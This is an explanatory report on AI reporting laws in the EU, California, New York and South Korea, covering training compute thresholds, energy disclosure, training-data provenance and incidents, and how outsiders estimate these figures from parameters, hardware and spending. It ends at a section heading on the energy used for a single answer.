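# AI reporting rules that depend on figures only developers hold

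## Which figures the law asks for and who can measure them

AI reporting rules are laws that require companies that train AI models, called developers here and "providers" in EU law, to record certain figures about their models and give them to a regulator, business customers or the public. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, as do several US states in their own laws. These rules often require four figures: the amount of computing used to train a model, the energy it uses, the sources of its training data, and the incidents it causes or is involved in.

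Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) must document the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Outsiders cannot measure this. The data centre's operator holds the electricity meter readings, and working out one model's share of the load requires the developer's own job records. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may never see the readings. Developers who do not know the energy figure may work it out from the computing they used, but outsiders cannot see how much computing that was either.

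### Who gets each figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Some legal duties apply only above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Energy is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes, while training runs use megawatt-hours, each equal to a million watt-hours. Provenance is the legal term for where data came from and how the developer obtained it.

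The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has the most detailed list of who may see which information. Developers can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. Under the form, the AI Office gets training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities get only its order of magnitude. Both get the figure for energy use. Businesses that build products on the model get neither figure. They learn the broad categories of training data, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, but not how the developer obtained or selected the data.

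The public gets a summary of the training content. California has a similar rule, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI available in the state to publish high-level data summaries since 1 January 2026, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of models with "systemic risk" commit to report serious incidents to the competent authorities, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do.

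| Figure | Main law | Who receives it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Developer; a cloud company can count the chip-hours it rented out |
| Energy | EU AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Data-centre operator or cloud company for the electricity; developer for one model's share of it |
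| Data sources | EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI; California's AB 2013 | Public (summary); business customers (categories); EU authorities, on request (more detail) | Developer; data suppliers for what they sold |
| Incidents | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | Developer; business customers for what happens in their own products |

Anyone not listed in the last column has to use proxies, which are substitutes for the figure that an outsider can observe or calculate. Using a proxy usually requires other unpublished numbers. Estimating training compute from a chip count requires the utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training run achieved. Estimating a data centre's total energy use from that of its computers requires the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the first divided by the second. For training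 data, the closest thing to a proxy is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training set.

### How much developers publish

The fullest measure of what developers disclose to the public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023 ("foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model"). For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent as a second searcher. Two people scored each item independently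 and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, and this step raised the average by almost ten points.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the test and to the companies scored, rather than from companies disclosing less. The team rewrote most of the test between the two editions. Of the indicators, 55 are new, only nine are unchanged, and several of the rest are harder to meet. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average. Among those nine, IBM and Writer gained a lot, while the other seven fell, Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29.

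Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training corpus (1.2 trillion tokens) in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

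IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society. Companies earned on average 15% of the points for the properties of their data and 26% for compute. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run, and only they disclosed its energy use. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key environmental information. The developers whose models probably took the most compute to train, according to outside estimates, disclosed the least about that compute.

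Calculating an incident rate means dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as conversations or miles, but no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said they themselves lack key information from the customers who deploy their models.

No 2026 edition of the Index had turned up by early December 2026. The version that Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 is the 2025 edition. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides newer but narrower evidence. It avoids the problem of the changing test by applying the same 24 indicators to 41 model releases from 17 families. Of 24 steps from one release to the next, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for training compute, though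 some reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail to earn the point. Anyone can download the weights of all 41 models. Developers of such models scored better in the 2025 Index than those who keep their weights private, so closed models are unlikely to score better on this test.

*MÖVE* (2026), a more lenient benchmark for the German public sector, found better results. It scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria from the AI Act, and the mean score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. The top score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers had the Act in mind from the start.

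### What a blank can mean

A figure may be missing from a developer's documentation for several reasons, which call for very different remedies: nobody has measured it, a supplier has it, only a regulator may see it, or the developer has it but won't disclose it.

Some energy figures do not yet exist in a comparable form because the Commission has not set a method for calculating them. Until it does, developers describe their own method on the Code's form. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study, procured by the Commission, on what the method should be. For now, two honest developers could count differently, for instance if only one included the experiments that came before the final training run, so ordering them to disclose their figures would produce two numbers that nobody could compare.

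The Code lets a developer enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information. The developer must state what kind of information it lacks. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman about this exemption in October 2025. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported his argument that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act. The Commission had answered that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* announced an inquiry into both points, with a first meeting due by 20 March 2026.

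The text seems to support Lagodinsky. Annex XI lets a developer that does not know its energy use estimate it from compute, which a developer nearly always knows. The Commission could reply that the annex requires its items only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", but that qualification has nothing to do with suppliers. It is also unclear how often the supplier is the obstacle. Of the ten companies that published no key environmental information, five (Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google and xAI) train on clusters they own.

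When only a regulator may see a figure, the developer can comply fully while the public learns nothing. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office obtains documentation through a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only what is strictly necessary. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. So a developer can have a compute figure correct to two digits while researchers still estimate it from chip counts. The AI Office may not have the figure either until it asks for it.

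A developer may also refuse to disclose a figure it has, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from a figure nobody has measured. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. For its 2025 model it gave neither figure, and wrote instead that its compute providers run sustainability and carbon-offset programmes. Since it had produced both figures the year before, it could presumably have produced them again.

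### Why developers hold figures back

The plainest reason developers give for withholding information is competition. On 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same reply, that the information is proprietary and that it keeps it private to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument when it sued over AB 2013, California's training data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Anthropic and OpenAI apparently found the law acceptable, since both have already published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case runs, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

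Google gave a more specific reason for keeping compute secret. It told the Index team that a FLOP count, combined with a parameter count and a summary of the data, would help rivals piece together its approach. This concern has some merit, because training compute grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of data, so anyone with two of those numbers can estimate the third. Google also said attackers could use the same details for reverse engineering. For training data, it cited the risk of poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in sources the developer is likely to use. These arguments are much stronger against publishing the figures than against giving them to a regulator that must keep them confidential, which is all the EU asks for on compute and energy.

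The evidence on contracts is thinner. After talking to companies, Wan and colleagues began giving credit to developers that lack a figure but name the supplier who has it, and generally also to developers that are clear that a contract forbids disclosure. This suggests that companies raise the problem, but not that it is common. On the difficulty of measurement, Google pointed to the lack of standard methods for environmental reporting, and one company that declined to take part in the Index said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

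Critics put more weight on legal liability, which was not among the reasons that Anthropic and Google gave the Index team. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and they point to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle one such case. They also argue that a company that publishes what its model might do wrong gives material for a lawsuit to anyone the model later harms. This is an inference about motives, and it explains secrecy about training data better than secrecy about compute. Companies disclose compute almost as rarely, but a FLOP count doesn't expose them to copyright claims, though it can put a model over a legal threshold.

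Wan and colleagues conclude that the main factor is each company's own choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model under the same market pressures as everyone else. That is fair up to a point, but neither IBM nor Writer was training at the frontier, where competitors could learn much more from a compute figure. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million.

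## Training compute and the thresholds that use it

A frontier model's training compute also determines which legal duties its developer has. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all reserve their heaviest duties for models above a compute threshold, so a developer that withholds the figure withholds the reason a law does or doesn't apply to it.

### What follows from crossing a threshold

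The EU has the lowest of these thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A developer that releases its model openly also loses an exemption from most of the Act's documentation duties. However, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

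California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than that amount, according to the National Law Review. Such a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies one. The most demanding duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state confidential summaries, according to the digest in LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

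SB 53 does not require anyone to state a model's FLOP count. The developer calculates it and decides whether the law requires a published report. If there is no report, the model may be below the compute threshold or the developer may have broken the law, and readers cannot tell which from the public record.

New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree also uses 10^26 FLOP, but a system must also meet conditions on its technology and likely impact. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier*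 (2026).

| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a transparency report; large developers also assess catastrophic risks |
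| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, as amended | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Conditions on technology and impact | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report the results to the ministry |

### What counts towards the total

A compute threshold needs a rule for what to count, because developers train a model in several stages. The longest has usually been pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes computation used for all the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Computation used to answer users after release does not count.

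The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, put this rule into practice. They accept any estimation method, provided the developer judges the result to be accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for a figure that isn't measured directly, but it means a developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, follow the guidelines correctly and owe the Commission no notification, even though it had used slightly more than 10^25. The margin also makes the second significant figure on the Code's documentation form fairly meaningless, since a reported 6.2 × 10^25 could be anything from 4.3 to 8.1 × 10^25.

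The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. Since companies book their chips well in advance, the guidelines call for them to estimate training compute before a large pretraining run begins. The Commission should therefore hear about a model months before anyone can test it.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often the company can't calculate that amount because the original developer hasn't published the total. In that case the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The rules provide such a fallback in only a few places.

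California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, so the same model could have a larger total under EU rules than under California's.

### Estimating compute from the model or the chips

The simplest outside estimate of training compute uses the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data.

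Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4. Meta published both inputs for its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the total Meta reported.

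Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula should include only those. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the threshold.

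Outsiders who don't know the size of the model can start from the hardware instead:

Training compute = chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 6 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation.

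An outsider would rarely know the duration or the utilisation this precisely. If the run could have lasted from 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% utilisation, the total is between about 3 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU threshold. Only a run of 120 days at 50% utilisation would just reach California's threshold. This example also assumes that the chip count is known exactly. If the true number could be 25% higher or lower, the range widens to between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26.

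Peak speed is a less safe input than it seems, because the figures on manufacturers' data sheets depend on the format of the numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek's report gives enough detail to use both formulas. Pretraining took 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speeds as the H100, and much of the work used 8-bit numbers. With the 16-bit speed and a guess of 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15% above the result from parameters and tokens. With the 8-bit speed and the same 40%, it gives 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the result from parameters and tokens. An outsider who learned that DeepSeek had used 8-bit numbers could thus make a worse estimate by switching to the faster speed without lowering the assumed utilisation, which is usually lower when measured against that speed.

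| Method | Inputs that are often public | Inputs that are usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Parameter count, for models with downloadable weights; token count, for some of them | Both, for closed models |
| Hardware | Peak speed; type of chip; sometimes the size of the cluster | Length of the run; share of the cluster it used; utilisation; number format |
| Benchmark scores | Scores | How efficiently the developer trained the model |
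| Spending or chip purchases | Company totals, from filings and the press | The share that went into one model |

Developers could easily supply the missing information. Wan and colleagues say that several companies first disclosed their FLOP counts and hardware in 2024, when the Index team asked them to write reports.

### Estimating compute from scores, spending and chip sales

For closed models, outsiders often have to infer compute from its effects or its cost. One approach is to find models with similar benchmark scores and known compute, and assume the closed model used about as much. This requires a common scale, since developers don't all report results on the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by fitting a statistical model that places each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single line.

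Although the scale doesn't depend on any assumption about compute, converting a score into FLOP requires one, and that assumption goes out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same score a year later with about a sixth of the compute. An outsider who compares a new model with a year-old one could therefore overestimate the new model's compute by a factor of six, even if both scores are accurate.

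Spending can be a good basis for estimating training compute when the figure covers a single model. In February 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. A cost of $20 million would give 1.4 × 10^25 and a cost of $60 million would give 4.3 × 10^25. All three estimates fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26.

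Company-wide spending is much less useful. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumptions, that would pay for about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, or seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the money must have gone on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. The total does not show how much, so even a very accurate figure leaves the size of any one run almost completely unknown.

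Chip sales are even less direct evidence of how much compute the leading developers use for training, because many other companies buy chips too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI also runs the best-known public database of training compute. It uses the developer's own figure if there is one, and otherwise estimates compute with the parameter or hardware formula. When the inputs for those formulas are missing, it uses benchmark scores and other indirect evidence. Each estimate is graded "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three, "likely" if it is probably within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if it is probably within a factor of about thirty.

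These bands are wide compared with the gap between the legal thresholds. A "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 runs from 3 × 10^24, where the EU's presumption does not apply, to 3 × 10^26, where both it and California's law apply. The database is very good for studying trends across hundreds of models, since many of the errors average out, but it was never meant for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a threshold. The section "How missing and wrong figures change decisions" covers how often an estimate puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

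### Why the total is getting harder to see

Both formulas work best for a model that a developer pretrains once and then releases. Developers now do a lot more than that.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from them takes more. An estimate based on the size of the pretraining data leaves out this compute, and outsiders can rarely add it because developers almost never publish the number of attempts. The omission can be large. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. The hardware formula includes this compute if the outsider knows how long the reinforcement learning lasted, but chips tend to run at lower utilisation while a model generates text,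 so the usual assumption of 40% may be too high.

Generating synthetic data adds compute outside the new model's own training run, possibly on other chips and months earlier. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. An outsider might see that the dataset is large without knowing that a model wrote it, or how much text the developer generated and then discarded.

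Distillation, or training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, causes a deeper problem because the student model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. The compute used to generate the outputs is fairly easy to count, but the student's ability depends mainly on the compute used to train the stronger model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. SB 53's definition has no such clause.

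Discarded runs, by contrast, make outside estimates too high. Developers run many experiments, and some large runs fail or get abandoned. An outsider who sees a cluster working for four months may count all of that time towards the released model. DeepSeek said that the chip-hours it published for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. A run whose results the developer threw away hasn't enhanced the model, and it would be strange if a failed run made the model more heavily regulated. The wording of recital 111 still leaves some room to argue that a failed run counts, because the developer presumably intended it to make the model more capable.

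A developer may continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name. California's rule counts the compute used to train the earlier model as well as the compute added for the new one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a new release builds on an earlier model or was trained from scratch, and the difference can change the total severalfold.

### Anthropic's statement about the 2026 Claude models

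In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount about its training compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He added that many of the models took considerably less and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and all other training after pretraining.

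*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion on the forum LessWrong the next day, in which Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, explained how he had revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had guessed that initial training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Kaplan's statement, he moved to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The parameter formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the old assumptions and 7.3 × 10^25 for the new ones. Neither change was very large, but together they cut the total by a factor of four and moved the model from well above California's threshold to below it. The number of parameters affects this kind of estimate twice, because a larger model also gets proportionally more data.

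Nesov also changed his hardware assumptions. He now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000, and 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones, which halves the peak speed. Together, these two changes give the same factor of four. The new assumptions are still guesses, and he chose them to fit what Anthropic had disclosed. Both sets of assumptions seemed sensible to a careful person, so the gap between their totals is a better measure of the uncertainty than either total.

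Epoch AI's estimates for older Claude models don't show the error Kaplan describes, though he was writing about the 2026 models. Epoch's database puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025, at roughly 3 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are well under 10^26, and the second is consistent with what Anthropic told Mollick. Testing Kaplan's claim properly would require Anthropic's total for each model, but he gave only an upper limit that applies to "most" of them. Even if Epoch had put a 2026 model at 3 × 10^26, a true value of 7 × 10^25 would still fall within the band for a "likely" estimate.

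Still, outsiders may plausibly err in the same direction. Anyone who infers compute from a model's abilities will overestimate it if the developer's methods have improved faster than expected, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Many estimators make the same assumption about how fast methods improve, so averaging their results would not remove the error.

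Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since California doesn't count a model trained with under 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported, the claim rests on the word of Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, and no outsider can check it. But I wouldn't give this motive much weight, because one model above that threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and Kaplan's wording doesn't rule one out. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

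The statement matters more for the individual models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so if Kaplan is right, most of the year's Claude releases didn't need one, including some of the most capable models then available. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them, although "considerably less" than 10^26 puts no lower bound on the compute they used.

### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

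Kaplan's figures strengthen the old objection that compute thresholds measure effort rather than danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better algorithms are the main reason. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 about fifteen months later. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

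A model's abilities also depend on how it is used after training, such as which tools it has and how long it can work on a problem. Some small models may be dangerous too. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes this position, arguing that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations, and that the results should determine the developer's obligations. It also argues that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate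 it before training starts, while benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model. Compute also still tracks capability across the field as a whole, and Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy.

The EU's threshold currently looks like a better filter than California's. If it fails, it will probably be by catching too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That would mean a lot of paperwork for models that are no longer remarkable. The Commission can respond by raising the threshold or accepting a developer's rebuttal, whereas a regulator whose threshold is too high gets no notification to act on.

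Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a steadier number of models, about 14 to 16 a year. But a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether it was covered.

Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count does not. But it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and outsiders would depend on the developer for this number too.

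The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's criteria include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else can verify this. Training compute does well on the first criterion and badly on the second, at least until regulators can compare a developer's total with cloud and chip records.

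California may also make its rules depend less on the compute figure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopts these standards without a compute threshold, a developer would gain much less from a training compute total just under 10^26 operations.

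## Energy used by a model

Training compute alone is not enough to work out how much electricity the training used, because the same number of operations takes more energy on older chips or in a data centre that uses a lot of power for cooling. After training, running the model uses energy every day, and the amount depends on how long the answers are and how many users share each server.

### What the Act requires and what the Code excuses

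Annex XI requires developers to report a model's energy consumption but does not specify whether that means training, use or both. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both. On the Code of Practice's form, the developer enters the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For use, it instead enters how much computation the model needs for a benchmark task, because the energy also depends on things outside the model, such as the hardware it runs on. A developer can therefore complete the form without telling the AI Office how much energy an answer takes.

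The legal dispute is about the training figure and the "N/A" that the Code allows in its place. Sergey Lagodinsky objected to this exemption in July 2025, just after the Code came out and three months before he complained to the European Ombudsman. He called it a major loophole and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025). Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

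The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to clarify its answer that it could judge the Code only as a whole, and to explain how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. On 8 October she closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

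This gave Lagodinsky less than he asked for. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to do anything, so closing the case did not remove the exemption. But developers who rely on it still take some risk, because the Code is voluntary but the Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission or the EU's courts could decide that "N/A" falls short of what Annex XI requires.

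A common method of measurement would reduce disputes over energy figures. The Commission's study on this took responses from April to 15 May 2026. According to Digital Watch, it asked developers, businesses that deploy AI, and suppliers of components and services whether they could get the data needed to assess energy use, and which performance measures to compare it with. The study should also help to design a possible energy and emissions label. A label would need a standard task, since a model uses far more energy to write a report than to answer yes or no. For closed models, the developer or its cloud company would also have to run the test, because nobody else can measure the servers' energy use.

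### Estimating the energy used in training

The usual formula for training energy is:

Training energy = chips × power per chip × hours × PUE

Meta published most of the figures for this formula for Llama 3.1 405B. Training took 30.8 million chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each one ran) on H100s rated at 700 watts. That comes to 21,600 megawatt-hours (MWh). With a PUE of 1.1, the total is about 24,000 MWh, roughly the electricity 2,000 American homes use in a year.

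The 700-watt figure covers only the chip. A server also has ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment, and Nvidia's server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the servers drew 70% of that maximum on average, the total would be about 30,000 MWh. A developer that uses the chip's rated power and one that counts the whole server could therefore report figures about 25% apart for the same run.

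A developer that rents its chips can make this kind of estimate without its supplier's help. Its bills list the chip-hours, and the manufacturer publishes the rated power. The developer may have to guess the PUE, but the plausible range is fairly narrow. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of 1.2 to 1.7, and the largest cloud companies report values closer to 1.1. Even a bad guess would therefore change the result by about half, so it is hard to see when a developer would need the Code's exemption.

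Estimating energy from a FLOP total, which Annex XI also allows, can produce larger errors. Wang and colleagues used this method for many of the 5,227 open models whose training emissions they estimated. They sorted the models by how much their developers had disclosed, then used patterns from the well-documented models to fill gaps in the partly documented ones. They made broader assumptions for the rest.

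When outsiders know only the compute used to train a model, they estimate the training time by dividing the total FLOP by the chips' combined maximum speed, adjusted for utilisation. They estimate the power by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, again adjusted for utilisation. They then multiply power by time to get the energy used. The number of chips and the utilisation cancel out, which helps because outsiders usually know neither. But this method assumes that a chip working at 40% of its maximum speed draws only 40% of its rated power, and in practice chips draw much more than that during training.

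For Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives about 7,500 MWh before cooling, around a third of the 21,600 MWh calculated from chip-hours. Wang and colleagues also multiply the training time by a factor for restarts and debugging, but that factor would have to be nearly three for the two figures to match. They put the uncertainty in their total for all 5,227 models at 40% either way, and the error for a single model can be larger. Until the Commission sets a method, a developer could use either calculation and truthfully say it had estimated its energy use from compute.

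Published energy figures for open models vary widely, mostly because the models do. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining figures from 0.8 MWh for OLMo 20M, a tiny research model, to 3,500 MWh for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is Meta's 5 million chip-hours multiplied by 700 watts per chip, so it leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. Few such figures include the experiments and failed runs before the final training run.

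### Estimating the energy used for one answer

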